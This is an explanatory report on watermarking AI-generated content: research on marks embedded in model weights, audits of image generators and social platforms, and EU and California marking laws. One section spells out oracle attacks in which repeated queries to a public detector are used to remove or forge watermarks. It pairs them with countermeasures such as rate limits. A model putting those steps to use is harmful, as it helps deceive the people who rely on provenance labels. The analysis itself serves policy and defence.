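Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) extended GaussMark in *MarkTune* by training the model further, rewarding text that scored highly on the detector and penalising a loss of quality. They report that the mark was nearly as easy to detect as strong watermarks added by the sampler, at similar text quality, and that it remained robust to the text edits and weight changes they tested.

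In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulated merging during training. At each step they blended the marked model with the unmarked original in random proportions and adjusted the marked model so that the blend would also produce marked text. Compared with ordinary distillation, this raised detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Training took about 48 GPU-hours instead of 16, a trivial amount of compute for a company that trains its own models.

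This matters because merging is common. Scharff and colleagues count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. But fine-tuning weakened the mark badly. The detector caught about 98% of passages before fine-tuning, but afterwards it caught only 15% to 25% of those on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28% to 40% of those on other subjects.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) reports the strongest results so far. Its method groups contexts by meaning, gives each group its own green list, and writes these preferences into the model's final layer, which scores each possible next token. A paraphrase usually keeps the original's meaning, so it tends to get the same list. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector caught 91% of paraphrased passages from Llama 2 and 79% of those from Mistral 7B.

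Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned the marked Llama 2 to follow instructions, as developers do to turn a raw model into a chatbot. Afterwards the detector still caught every news passage, but only 70% of answers to instructions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot to write. With the distilled green list, the detection rate on those answers was 9%.

OpenStamp's detector compares how likely a text is under the marked model and under the original, so the developer has to keep the original weights secret. OpenStamp therefore can't mark a model whose original weights are already public. The detector also has no guaranteed false-positive rate, because the typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. A positive result is therefore poor evidence against a person accused of using AI.

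Souverain recommends more research on marks in the weights, partly because they could withstand quantization, pruning (deleting the less important weights) and fine-tuning better than other methods. The tests support this for quantization and pruning but not for fine-tuning. They also mostly measure accidental loss of the mark. Someone who wants unmarked text can fine-tune the model to remove the mark, or download one of the many good unmarked models. Nearly all the tests used models with about 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than today's leading open models.

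### An audit of 50 image generators

Even a fragile mark would help if companies that build products on open models left it in place. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig checked what such companies did, more than a year before the EU's marking duty began. They chose 50 popular image generators, mainly from top search results and app store listings, and made at least two images with each. One prompt was harmless ("A PhD student") and the other asked for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's.

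They then read each product's documentation and any available code, and inspected the images' metadata. They also ran the detectors they could obtain: Google's, the Content Credentials detector, and the detector for the open-source watermarking library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use.

| Type of generator | Number tested | Mark found or documented | Mark in only some images |
|---|---|---|---|
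| Company runs its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Product uses another company's named model | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Model or demo on Hugging Face | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Product runs an unnamed model under its own brand | 15 | 2 | 1 |

The audit's headline figure of 38% adequate marking represents 19 of the 50 generators, including five that marked only some images. The other 14 (28%) marked consistently. Six of the 19 relied only on ordinary metadata. Nine generators put a visible notice on their images, but five of those let users remove it, in some cases by paying.

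A developer's own product may mark images when its models hosted elsewhere do not. Stability AI's DreamStudio marked its pictures, but the three Stable Diffusion models tested through Hugging Face's built-in interface produced images with no detectable mark. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev also produced unmarked images on Hugging Face, although the company's published code includes a watermarking library.

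Nine of the 15 products in the second group named a model from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, or one derived from theirs. Only four of the nine produced any marked images, and three of those did so inconsistently. The fourth, Mistral's chatbot Le Chat, attached Content Credentials to its images. Whether a product marked its images therefore depended mostly on the company running it, not on the model developer's intentions.

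Two images are a small sample for a product that offers several models, and the detectors would have missed any secret watermark. Some companies may have started marking their output since August 2026. The audit is better evidence that a model's marks don't carry over to products built on it than of how many generators mark their output today.

Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that the few developers whose models supply this market should build stronger marks into the models. Companies would then have to remove a mark deliberately instead of having to add one. This reasoning applies well to honest firms, which have little reason to retrain a model just to remove a mark. For images, though, it requires a more durable method than Stable Signature.

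### What EU law asks of open models

The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that the exemption does not cover Article 50. A free, open-source image generator must mark its output just as ChatGPT must.

The larger gap comes from the Act's distinction between systems and models. According to one of its recitals, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. A developer that publishes only weights therefore has no duty to mark anything. The duty falls on whoever adds the interface, often a small app company that is less able to build a good watermark than the developer. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest treating a ready-to-use API (a connection through which other software can call the model) as a system, or classing the most advanced image models as posing systemic risk, which would bring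 extra duties. Neither change would do much about weights that people run at home.

The European Commission's Code of Practice is lenient on open models. It encourages model developers to build in watermarks and provide detectors, but does not require this. Signatories with open-source systems or models do not have to ban the removal of metadata in their terms of use. They can instead tell users in the documentation that keeping it is good practice. This fits open-source licences, which generally let people modify the software as they like, but it also means users can ignore the note without breaking a rule.

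Signatories must normally protect the private keys that sign metadata, but the Code makes an exception where this is impossible, for example when the software runs on the user's own machine. The software then needs a key on that machine to sign a picture, and a user who extracts the key could sign a real photograph as if the AI system had made it. A signature made with such a key is therefore little better than ordinary metadata. The exception is still reasonable, because without it local software would often produce no signed record, and most users will never look for the key.

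### California's licence rule

Under California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, a covered provider that licenses its system to another company must require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to add the hidden disclosure the law demands. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. The law covers images, audio and video but not text.

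The rule works well when a business customer uses the model through the provider's servers, because the provider can cut off access. Revocation ends a user's legal permission to use downloaded weights but leaves the file on their computer. The provider also normally cannot see what people do with their own copies, so it may not know about the change.

Some common open licences make this harder still. Apache 2.0, for example, grants an expressly irrevocable copyright licence. A developer that wanted to keep the power to revoke would have to choose another licence, and some people would then no longer call the model open source.

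The rule could also catch people who never meant to break it. If a design studio fine-tunes an image model on its own drawings and this happens to destroy a mark in the weights, the model may no longer be able to add the disclosure. The rule depends on what the provider knows about the modified system, not on why the licensee modified it, so the studio could lose its licence for an ordinary use of an open model. Someone who removes the mark on purpose would keep their licence if the provider didn't find out.

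### Developer, host and private user

A regulator can fairly easily reach the developer of a well-known open model, since the company has a name, an address and usually commercial products. But under EU law, a developer that publishes only weights has no marking duty for the regulator to enforce. The duty does cover the developer's own apps, and an authority could test them as it would any other generator.

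Companies that run an open model for customers are the most useful enforcement target in the EU. They control the software, they have the duty to mark, and an official can download a picture from their website and check it. But there are many of them. Only a handful of the 40 products outside Hugging Face in the audit came from companies listed in an EU country, and Rijsbosch and colleagues warned in September 2026 that widespread adoption of marks might be difficult to enforce. App stores and payment companies might be easier to pressure than an app maker on another continent, but Article 50 gives them no marking duty.

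A site such as Hugging Face is harder to classify. If it only stores weights for download, it does not supply an AI system. If it also has a page where visitors can generate pictures from prompts, Rijsbosch and colleagues think it may be the provider, even though it doesn't control the model and the model's owner can change the page's settings. Under California's 2025 amendments, from January 2027 a site that offers generative AI systems for download must not knowingly offer one that fails to add the required disclosures. The word "knowingly" protects a host that has never checked its models, but a complaint about a particular model would make the host aware of the problem.

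People who publish a modified model fall between these groups. Fábrega and colleagues quote a California bill, AB 3211, that counted anyone who "substantially modifies" a publicly available system as a provider. This would have covered a hobbyist who published a model with the mark removed, but the bill never became law.

In practice, marking laws do not reach private users. The EU's exemption for personal use covers most of them, and the Code's documentation note does not bind them. An authority would also have no way to know that someone had generated a picture at home, because no developer, host or detector would have a record of it.

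## California's law and the duty to offer a detector

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies that make AI generators to put a hidden mark in the images, audio and video their systems produce, and to give the public a free tool that finds the mark. The California Legislature created the Act in *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), with a start date of January 2026. Its *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the start to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's marking duty began, and added duties for platforms, sites that host AI models, and camera makers. Senate Bill 1000 then replaced most of the providers' duties on 30 September 2026, about eight weeks after they began, so descriptions of the Act from before October are partly out of date. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit news organisation, publishes the final text of Senate Bill 1000.

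| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Providers | Mark images, audio and video, and offer a free tool that finds the marks |
| 1 January 2027 | Large platforms | Look for standard provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2027 | Sites that offer AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the marks |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | In new products, embed a hidden record of the device, date and time by default |
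| 1 January 2029 | Providers of assistive technology | Comply with the Act, which exempts them until then |

The camera rule makes more sense as part of a larger plan. According to *SB 1000* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, the state wants to label all AI content "fake", label much real content "real", and display both labels prominently online.

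### Who must comply

The original Act covered only generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Senate Bill 1000 removed that threshold, so the same duties now apply to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that the public in California can use, from Google to a student who puts a small image generator online. Television, streaming, film and interactive services used to be exempt if users did not create the content. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the bill limited this exemption to video games without user-created content.

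The Act does not require marks on text, but it counts systems that write text as generative AI. Read literally, it therefore requires the maker of a text-only chatbot to offer a tool for checking pictures, even though the chatbot cannot make them. A prosecutor is unlikely to enforce this requirement. The lack of marking rules for text is the clearest difference from EU law, although the chairs of the European working group on marking called the two sets of rules aligned in a statement published in the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

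Senate Bill 1000 also softened the licence rule for companies that build on another firm's system. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled the marks now has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it.

### A mark that is "extraordinarily difficult to remove"

The hidden mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created the content or altered it. It must work with the provider's checking tool and with widely recognised industry standards, and it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". These requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible.

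No single technique satisfies the whole list. Signed metadata can hold all the information and follows a recognised standard, but a screenshot removes it. A watermark is harder to remove but holds little data. Google's SynthID-O holds 136 bits, which a standard 128-bit identifier would nearly fill. The Act allows a mark to supply the information through a link to a permanent website, so a watermark whose identifier leads to an online record comes closest to meeting the requirements. The EU's Code of Practice is more realistic because it lets companies meet its criteria by combining several marks.

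If an attack can remove a watermark in half a second per image, as Cao and colleagues reported for theirs on SynthID, no current image watermark is known to be "extraordinarily difficult" to remove, and providers will have to rely on the Act's wording about feasibility. That wording protects them less when ordinary editing destroys the mark. The Act lists cropping and resizing as "minor modifications", though the list's purpose is to excuse providers from marking pictures that their systems only crop or brighten. Still, a company whose mark disappears when an image is cropped, as Meta's often did, would struggle to call it extraordinarily difficult to remove.

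The bill's author, state senator Josh Becker, conceded in the committee's analysis that some methods cannot yet withstand attacks, or even file compression and added noise. Tamim and Khan quote the Act's wording on permanence when they argue that watermarks make poor court evidence, but they tested only text, which California does not require to be marked.

Becker also worried that platforms would not look for the marks. From January 2027, they must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Under the original Act, a company could have complied by using a private format that no platform had to read, so Senate Bill 1000 added the requirement to work with industry standards. Content Credentials clearly qualify as a standard, but it is less clear whether platforms must look for one company's proprietary watermark. If they don't have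 to, they could comply while ignoring the mark most likely to survive a screenshot.

### Why the visible label went

The 2024 Act required providers to let users add a visible label to what they made, but Senate Bill 1000 deleted this requirement. Becker argued that visible labels suggest that labelled content is suspect and unlabelled content authentic, whether or not either is true. The option would have done little to prevent deception anyway, since a person planning to deceive others would not choose it. Without it, viewers in California depend on platforms to turn hidden marks into visible notices, which platforms do not have to do until January 2027.

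### Penalties

The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For providers, platforms and device makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that offered no checking tool for a year would owe about $1.8 million. It is unclear whether every unmarked picture also counts as a violation. The state attorney general, a city attorney or a county's lawyers can bring a case and recover their legal fees if they win. The penalty for falsely presenting a generator as assistive technology is $50,000 a day.

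The flat daily penalty made some sense when the Act covered only popular services. Without that threshold, Google and the student with the small image generator face the same amount, which is trivial for Google but would ruin the student. EU fines, by contrast, depend partly on turnover. Senate Bill 1000 also ended lawsuits filed before it took effect if the conduct at issue is now lawful, so nobody can sue a company for failing to offer the visible label in August.

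### Pressure from Washington

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws. In January 2026 the attorney general created a task force to challenge them in court, criticizing "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" in the memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department joined the suit, objecting to what it saw as compulsory diversity policies, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal court challenge to a state AI law since the president ordered the campaign against such laws.

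xAI is also fighting California in a federal appeals court, but over a different statute. That one requires AI companies to disclose what they trained their models on, and a lower court refused to suspend it, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports.

Congress could do more damage to the Transparency Act. A draft House bill would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Whether that phrase covers a duty to mark pictures is debatable, because the duty falls on developers but concerns what their systems produce. A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of this appears to have changed the Act's duties or dates by early December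 2026.

### What the free tool must do

Senate Bill 1000 renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate because the tool checks for a provider's own mark and cannot determine whether another system made the content.

The tool must be free and open to the public. Users must be able to upload a file or paste a link, and to use the tool without visiting the provider's website, for example through an API. The tool must show any data it finds about the system that made the content. It must not show personal information unless the person concerned has agreed after a warning that nobody can recall copies already in circulation. Instead of building a tool, a provider may send users to another company's, if that tool meets the same conditions and can read the provider's marks. This should help the small companies that the Act now covers.

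The Act sets no accuracy requirement for the tool. The tool must let a user "assess" whether the provider's system made the content, and the provider must collect feedback and use what is relevant in any attempt to improve the tool. A provider that offers no tool is therefore easy to prosecute, but a case against one whose tool misses half its pictures would be much harder. The prosecutor would probably argue that the mark was too easy to remove or lacked the compatibility with the tool that the Act requires.

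### What testers found in August

Just after the laws took effect, Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, tested how well companies met this duty. They chose companies whose products exceeded California's threshold at the time, a million monthly visitors, according to the traffic trackers Semrush or Similarweb. The 13 were Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the maker of the chatbot Grok, the avatar companies HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. They left out Anthropic because it does not make photorealistic images or video.

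Seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated public detector. The testers ran 243 tests, and only one company's detector recognised every image made with that company's tool.

The first finding is strong evidence of poor compliance, because these were large companies with almost two years' notice of the California law. They were not necessarily breaking EU law in August, because products already on the market had until December to comply. Some of the seven may comply with California's Act today by linking to someone else's tool, which Senate Bill 1000 expressly permits.

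The second finding needs more care because the 243 tests covered six detectors, or about 40 each if they were spread evenly. Even a detector that got all 40 right could miss up to about 7% of similar files, and an imperfect score could mean a few errors or many. But the companies were checking their own output, which is the easiest task for a detector.

### How a public detector helps an attacker

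A public detector lets a reporter check a picture in seconds, but it makes oracle attacks possible. Suppose someone has a marked picture and a badly blurred copy in which the detector finds no mark. They mix the two half and half and submit the result. If the detector still finds the mark, they add more of the blurred copy, and if it doesn't, they add less. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers give the smallest share of the blurred copy that defeats the detector, to within about one part in 1,000 (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

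A more patient attacker then adjusts small regions one at a time, which takes many more attempts but does less visible damage. A forger can run the same search in reverse, mixing a faint copy of a marked picture into a real photograph until the detector reports a mark. Both attacks are easier if the tool shows a confidence score, because the attacker learns whether each change helped.

A provider can restrict access in several ways, and each protects against something different.

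| Access to the detector | Who can check | Help to someone removing a mark | Help to a forger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, without limits | Anyone | Unlimited attempts | Unlimited attempts |
| Open, with a limit on checks | Anyone, a few files at a time | Crude removal stays easy, careful removal slows down | Forgery slows down |
| Approved users only | Journalists, regulators, researchers | Little, unless an approved account leaks | Little, unless an approved account leaks |
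| Anyone can run the checking software | Anyone, on their own computer | Unlimited attempts that nobody sees | Little, because only the provider can sign |

Rate limits don't stop the ten-step search, but they can stop longer ones. At 50 checks a day, an attack that needs 5,000 checks takes 100 days. With 100 free accounts it takes one day, so the limit works only if the provider can tell that the accounts belong to one person.

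California's privacy rules make it harder to protect a public detector from attack. A provider may not demand more personal information than it strictly needs to comply with the Act, so it may have trouble asking for proof of identity. It also may not keep personal information from users or their files longer than compliance strictly requires, although near-identical uploads are the clearest sign of an attack. The Act allows "reasonable limitations" on access to counter "demonstrable risks" to the system or malicious use of the tool. That exception should cover a daily cap or blocking an obvious attacker, but a provider that admitted only approved users would struggle to call its tool "publicly accessible". The text detectors for Claude and ChatGPT do admit only approved users, but they don't break the California rule because it does not cover text.

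The last row of the table describes publicly verifiable schemes. Signed metadata already works this way, because anyone can check a signature with a public key that cannot create new ones. A watermark with this property would let people check pictures without trusting a company's website. However, a common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, nearly four times SynthID-O's capacity, and a forger might copy a valid signature from one picture to another unless the scheme ties it to the content. Tying it to the content makes the signature easier to break by editing. These schemes also don't hinder removal, since attackers can run the checker themselves as often as they like.

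For pictures, the best compromise is probably a public tool that gives a plain verdict and limits daily use, plus a more detailed tool for approved investigators. This arrangement would not stop experts, who have attacks that need no detector, but it would keep the public tool from making a casual attacker's work much easier.

### Many detectors and no useful "no"

Someone with a suspicious video may have to try several companies' detectors, and EBU Spotlight found that their file size limits also differ. In the summer, Google's detector took files of up to 100 MB, Meta's took videos of up to 50 MB, and TikTok's took images of up to 20 MB and videos of up to 100 MB. A user with an 80 MB video from Meta's tools would have to compress it before Meta's detector could check it, and compression might damage the mark.

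A negative result from a detector provides very little information, though a positive one is informative. Suppose 500 of 1,000 suspicious pictures are AI-made. One company's system made 20% of these, and its marks survive in 80% of them, so its detector finds 80 pictures. Among the 920 it doesn't flag, 420 are AI-made, so a negative result lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 50% to 46%. If six detectors together cover 70% of the AI-made pictures, with the same survival rate, they find 280. After six negative results, the chance is still 31%, even if none of the detectors produces false positives.

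A shared detector would save reporters time by giving the same answer after one upload. The EU's interoperability deadline in February 2027 and companies' adoption of SynthID both offer this benefit. But a negative result would not be much stronger evidence that a picture isn't AI-generated, because the AI pictures it misses either never had a mark or have lost it. Forensic classifiers such as Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, which Nvidia aims at newsrooms and broadcasters, don't depend on marks, but EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demo version.

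### What other American bills ask for

California's drafting problems are common. Fábrega and colleagues studied 43 legislative documents from 2022 to the start of 2025, mostly from US states and Congress. Seven had become law and 36 were failed bills. Two researchers sorted the provisions by theme and checked that their classifications were consistent. The collection ends before Assembly Bill 853, Senate Bill 1000 and the EU's code, so it is better evidence of how legislators first approached marking than of current law.

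Six bills regulated AI without defining it. A 3050 defined "AI-generating entity" to include any business that produces AI-generated material, so a newspaper that illustrates an article with Google's image generator would count as one, just as Google would. H 5450 covered only deceptive media showing a person's appearance, speech or conduct, while A 7106 covered anything that "includes any synthetic media", even a feature film with one AI-made background.

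Fábrega and colleagues warn that a duty to mark all of a system's "outputs" may be impossible to meet if a court reads it literally. A chatbot's one-word answer, such as "Yes", is an output but is too short to hold a watermark. The EU exempts very short text, while California's law leaves out text and includes the feasibility condition. A law without such limits would put every provider in breach as soon as it took effect, leaving prosecutors to decide whom to pursue.

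They are also concerned that bans on removing marks may cover research, since researchers have to remove a watermark to measure how well it survives. A ban that ignored motive could also cover the Reuters journalists who cropped Meta's pictures, or even someone who loses the metadata by taking a screenshot. California avoids this problem for ordinary users because its ban on stripping provenance data applies only to large platforms that do it knowingly.

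Fábrega and colleagues still want governments to use law to get marks adopted and encourage common standards, because companies have little commercial reason to mark their output. OpenAI reportedly held back its first ChatGPT watermark partly because it might reduce use of the product. The researchers also want independent assessment of how well the techniques work, and measures that don't depend on marks, such as teaching people that a video is not proof of what it shows.

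California's Act does not provide for independent assessment of the marks or the tools, but in the same session the state passed two laws on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as creating a state-recognised framework with independent verification organisations. Those organisations could be well placed to test detectors if the state or the providers asked them to.

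## Content Credentials on social media platforms

Few people will check a suspicious picture in their feed with a company's detector, so most depend on the platform to look for a mark and label the picture. TikTok and YouTube say the marks they look for include Content Credentials, the signed metadata standard run by C2PA. Instagram refers more loosely to industry-standard signals, and X has not published its method.

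### What a credential contains

When someone makes a picture with an image generator that supports C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, the generator first writes a set of assertions, statements recording which tool made the file, when, and that the source was an AI model. It adds a hash of the picture's data as another assertion, which ties the record to that picture alone. It then builds a claim, a short list that includes a hash of each assertion, signs the claim with a private key, and embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the image file.

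One signature protects everything because the hashes are nested. If someone changes "made by an AI model" to "taken with a camera", the assertion's hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and only someone with the company's key can re-sign the claim in its name.

Checking software checks the signature, then the signer, then the picture's hash. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists three results a reader may see. "Valid" means the record and content are intact but the signer may not be on C2PA's list. "Trusted" means the signer is on it. "No Content Credentials found" means either no tool attached a record or something removed it, and the check does not show which.

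The hash leaves out the record itself, which is stored inside the file and cannot contain its own hash. The specification also lets software leave ordinary metadata, such as a photograph's date, out of the hash. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that a provenance system should detect a change to any part of the file.

An editing program that supports Content Credentials adds a new record and keeps the old one as an "ingredient". A picture that somebody generates, crops and pastes into a collage can therefore carry its whole history. Software can usually check only the latest record against the file, because the earlier versions of the picture are no longer there. For the earlier records, the reader relies on a note that the editing program checked them at the time.

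### How a file loses its credential

A screenshot is a new file, so it has no credential. Most software that recompresses a picture does not copy the credential to the new file. If it did, the file would fail the check, because saving a picture at a lower JPEG quality changes nearly all its data, even if the picture looks the same, so the hash would no longer match.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), most upload paths strip credentials. A platform can still label a picture if it reads the credentials before compressing the file. But the credentials will be missing for whoever handles the file next, such as a viewer who downloads it and posts it elsewhere. To prevent that, the platform would have to sign a new record for the compressed copy and list the original as an ingredient. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms explore adding such records.

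Anyone can also deliberately delete the record before posting. Susser and colleagues point out that deterring this would require treating a missing credential as suspicious, which only makes sense if real photographs have credentials too. C2PA's guidance is that organisations should treat content without credentials "cautiously", but in an explainer C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether to distrust such content, and adds that the standard isn't meant to create two tiers of media. By May 2026 only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests. Other products use the standard without having been tested, but most files still have no credential, so suspicion would fall mainly on legitimate files.

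### Getting the record back from a watermark

C2PA addresses stripping by keeping a second copy of the record on a server and hiding a pointer to it in the picture. *Durable Content Credentials*, from the Adobe-associated Content Authenticity Initiative, describes the procedure. The generator adds a watermark to the picture that holds a short identifier and indicates where the record is stored. It then computes a fingerprint of the picture, adds the identifier and fingerprint to the record, signs the record, and stores one copy in the file and another online.

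If the Content Credentials are missing from a picture's file, the checking software reads the identifier from the watermark and fetches the stored record. It compares the picture's fingerprint with the one in the record, in case somebody has copied the watermark from another picture, and then verifies the signature.

A record recovered this way still gives only a lower-confidence result if the picture has been compressed. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from metadata, watermark and fingerprint checks. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all 20 included a matching hash.

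They advise platforms to show the public high-confidence results by default and to clearly distinguish weaker ones. That is sensible for a claim such as "this newspaper published this photograph", where a small edit could matter a lot. It looks too strict for a plain AI label, since a recompressed synthetic picture is still synthetic. However, a real photograph with one trivial AI edit may carry the same watermark as a fully synthetic one, and only the full record would show how little had changed.

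### The upload test of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues tested what four platforms do with these marks. They asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and a video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool made both, so they got nine images and eight videos. Using metadata inspection and three public checking tools, they found machine-readable signals in 15 of the 17 files. The other two, from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

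The researchers posted the files publicly from an empty account, waited 24 hours, noted whether the platform had added a label, and deleted the posts. YouTube accepted only the videos, so there were 59 uploads in total. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61%).

| Platform | Uploads labelled | Files with signals that it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | Kling's image and video |
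| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | OpenAI's image and video; images from Adobe, Kling and Runway |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Meta's image; everything from Adobe, CapCut, HappyHorse and Kling |
| YouTube (video only) | 5 of 8 (63%) | Videos from Grok, Kling and OpenAI |

The 61% is slightly unfair to the platforms because it includes seven uploads of Luma's files, which had no machine-readable signal. The platforms labelled two of them anyway. Without Luma, they labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%.

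Platforms did not always label files that carried Content Credentials. X labelled all files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway but none from Adobe or CapCut, though a public tool could verify the credentials in files from all six. TikTok labelled Adobe's video but not its image. Only Gemini's files were labelled on every platform tested.

After the test, the researchers downloaded their own posts where the platforms allowed it and checked them again. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools detect. This is consistent with watermarks surviving processing that destroys metadata. TikTok consistently added its own signal, including a Content Credential, and some of the YouTube files also had one. A labelled picture downloaded from X would usually reach the next platform without its metadata.

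### Deepfakes already in circulation

The upload test used files with their signals intact, which is the easiest case. To see what happens to ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from the four platforms at the end of August 2026. They searched for 15 words linked to public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and five linked to AI, such as "deepfake". They then examined a random sample of 500 posts, with 100 from the risk searches and 25 from the AI searches on each platform.

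Three of the researchers annotated the posts, and at least two judged each one. They followed the European Commission's reading of a deepfake as realistic content that resembles people, places or events that exist or plausibly could, and that would falsely appear authentic. They judged whether a post fit this definition from the perspective of a viewer with little digital experience who watches once at normal speed.

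The searches returned 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 posts from the risk searches. Only 14 of those 43 (33%) had a label on the platform, added by either the platform or the person posting. Deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views and an average of 8 million, so a few must have reached very large audiences. Labels were much more common on posts from the AI searches, perhaps because people who write "deepfake" in a caption are also willing to use the platform's label.

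Even when a post is labeled, the label may be hard to notice. All the labels found on TikTok and X were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest appeared in the post's description, which takes one or two taps to open.

Because the sample is only 43 posts, the true rate for similar content could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%, and the figures for single platforms are based on only a handful of posts each. The researchers caution that their results are not platform-wide rates, because they chose the search words, used new accounts, and collected posts at one point in time, while policies change often. They uploaded the test files from a single account over a short period, which may have affected the labelling. They also did not count posts that the platforms had already removed.

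The posts were difficult to judge. Agreement between the annotators was moderate to substantial before they settled their differences by discussion. They marked a post as generated only when they saw clear signs, and five posts they had classed as unclear or apparently genuine had an AI label. The most convincing fakes are therefore probably missing from the 43 posts, and nobody knows how often platforms label those fakes.

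### Earlier tests and what improved

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a much smaller test. Its reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a Content Credential, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight stripped the credential. Only YouTube disclosed anything, and it put the notice in the description, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" and no mention of AI.

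Indicator ran its first audit in October 2025. Pinterest labelled the most, 55%, while TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 items with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105.

| Test | Material | Platforms | Labelled |
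|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video | 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 items from three companies | 5 | From 14% to 67%, depending on platform |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files from ten tools | 4 | 61% |

The last column cannot be read as a trend because the tests used different tools and covered different platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest, which performed best in March, were not in the September test, while X was. In March, results also depended on the device used for uploading. A platform that labels everything from Google and nothing from Adobe will score well or badly depending on how many files from each the tester chooses.

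In the March audit, Instagram labelled 14% of the files, which came from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September it labelled all five files from those companies. Five files is a very small sample, but a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance. IPTC concluded in March that Instagram read the ordinary metadata tag that Meta uses but not Content Credentials. By September Instagram was labelling files from six companies that use Content Credentials, so it had probably begun to read them.

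Every platform except Instagram did better in Indicator's second audit than in its first. X now labels some content automatically. In January 2026, according to a UK parliamentary briefing, it had no specific AI-labelling measures beyond its Community Notes. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May, and the share of its posts with a label rose sharply for uploads from the third quarter.

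### What EU law asks of platforms and users

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, including all four in the September test. They must identify and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public security or fundamental rights. Article 35 lists measures they may take. One, in point (k), is to make generated or manipulated images, audio and video "distinguishable through prominent markings" if they resemble real people or events and falsely appear authentic. The same point includes giving users an easy way to flag such content.

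Platforms can choose measures from the list or use others, as long as the result is reasonable, proportionate and effective. Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes*, a law firm's analysis, interprets point (k) as preferring labels to removal when a deepfake is deceptive but otherwise legal. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines go further and recommend, without requiring, clear labels that remain when people reshare a post. The Act also obliges platforms to enforce their own terms of use. That gives a regulator some basis to act against TikTok, which requires users to label realistic AI content, and less against X, which does not.

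According to the AI Act's recitals, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the marking duties should help very large platforms deal with systemic risk. The provider marks the file, and the platform can use the mark to warn viewers, but no provision of the Act obliges the platform to do so.

The person who posts the content often has no duty either. Businesses and other professional users have had to disclose their deepfakes since 2 August 2026, with no grace period, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means* (2026). People acting in a personal, non-professional capacity are exempt. The European Commission treats an activity as professional if it regularly brings an economic benefit, so a creator who regularly earns money from posting must disclose. Someone who posts a fake video of a politician without earning money from it appears to be exempt, however many people watch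 it, though other laws, such as those on defamation, still apply.

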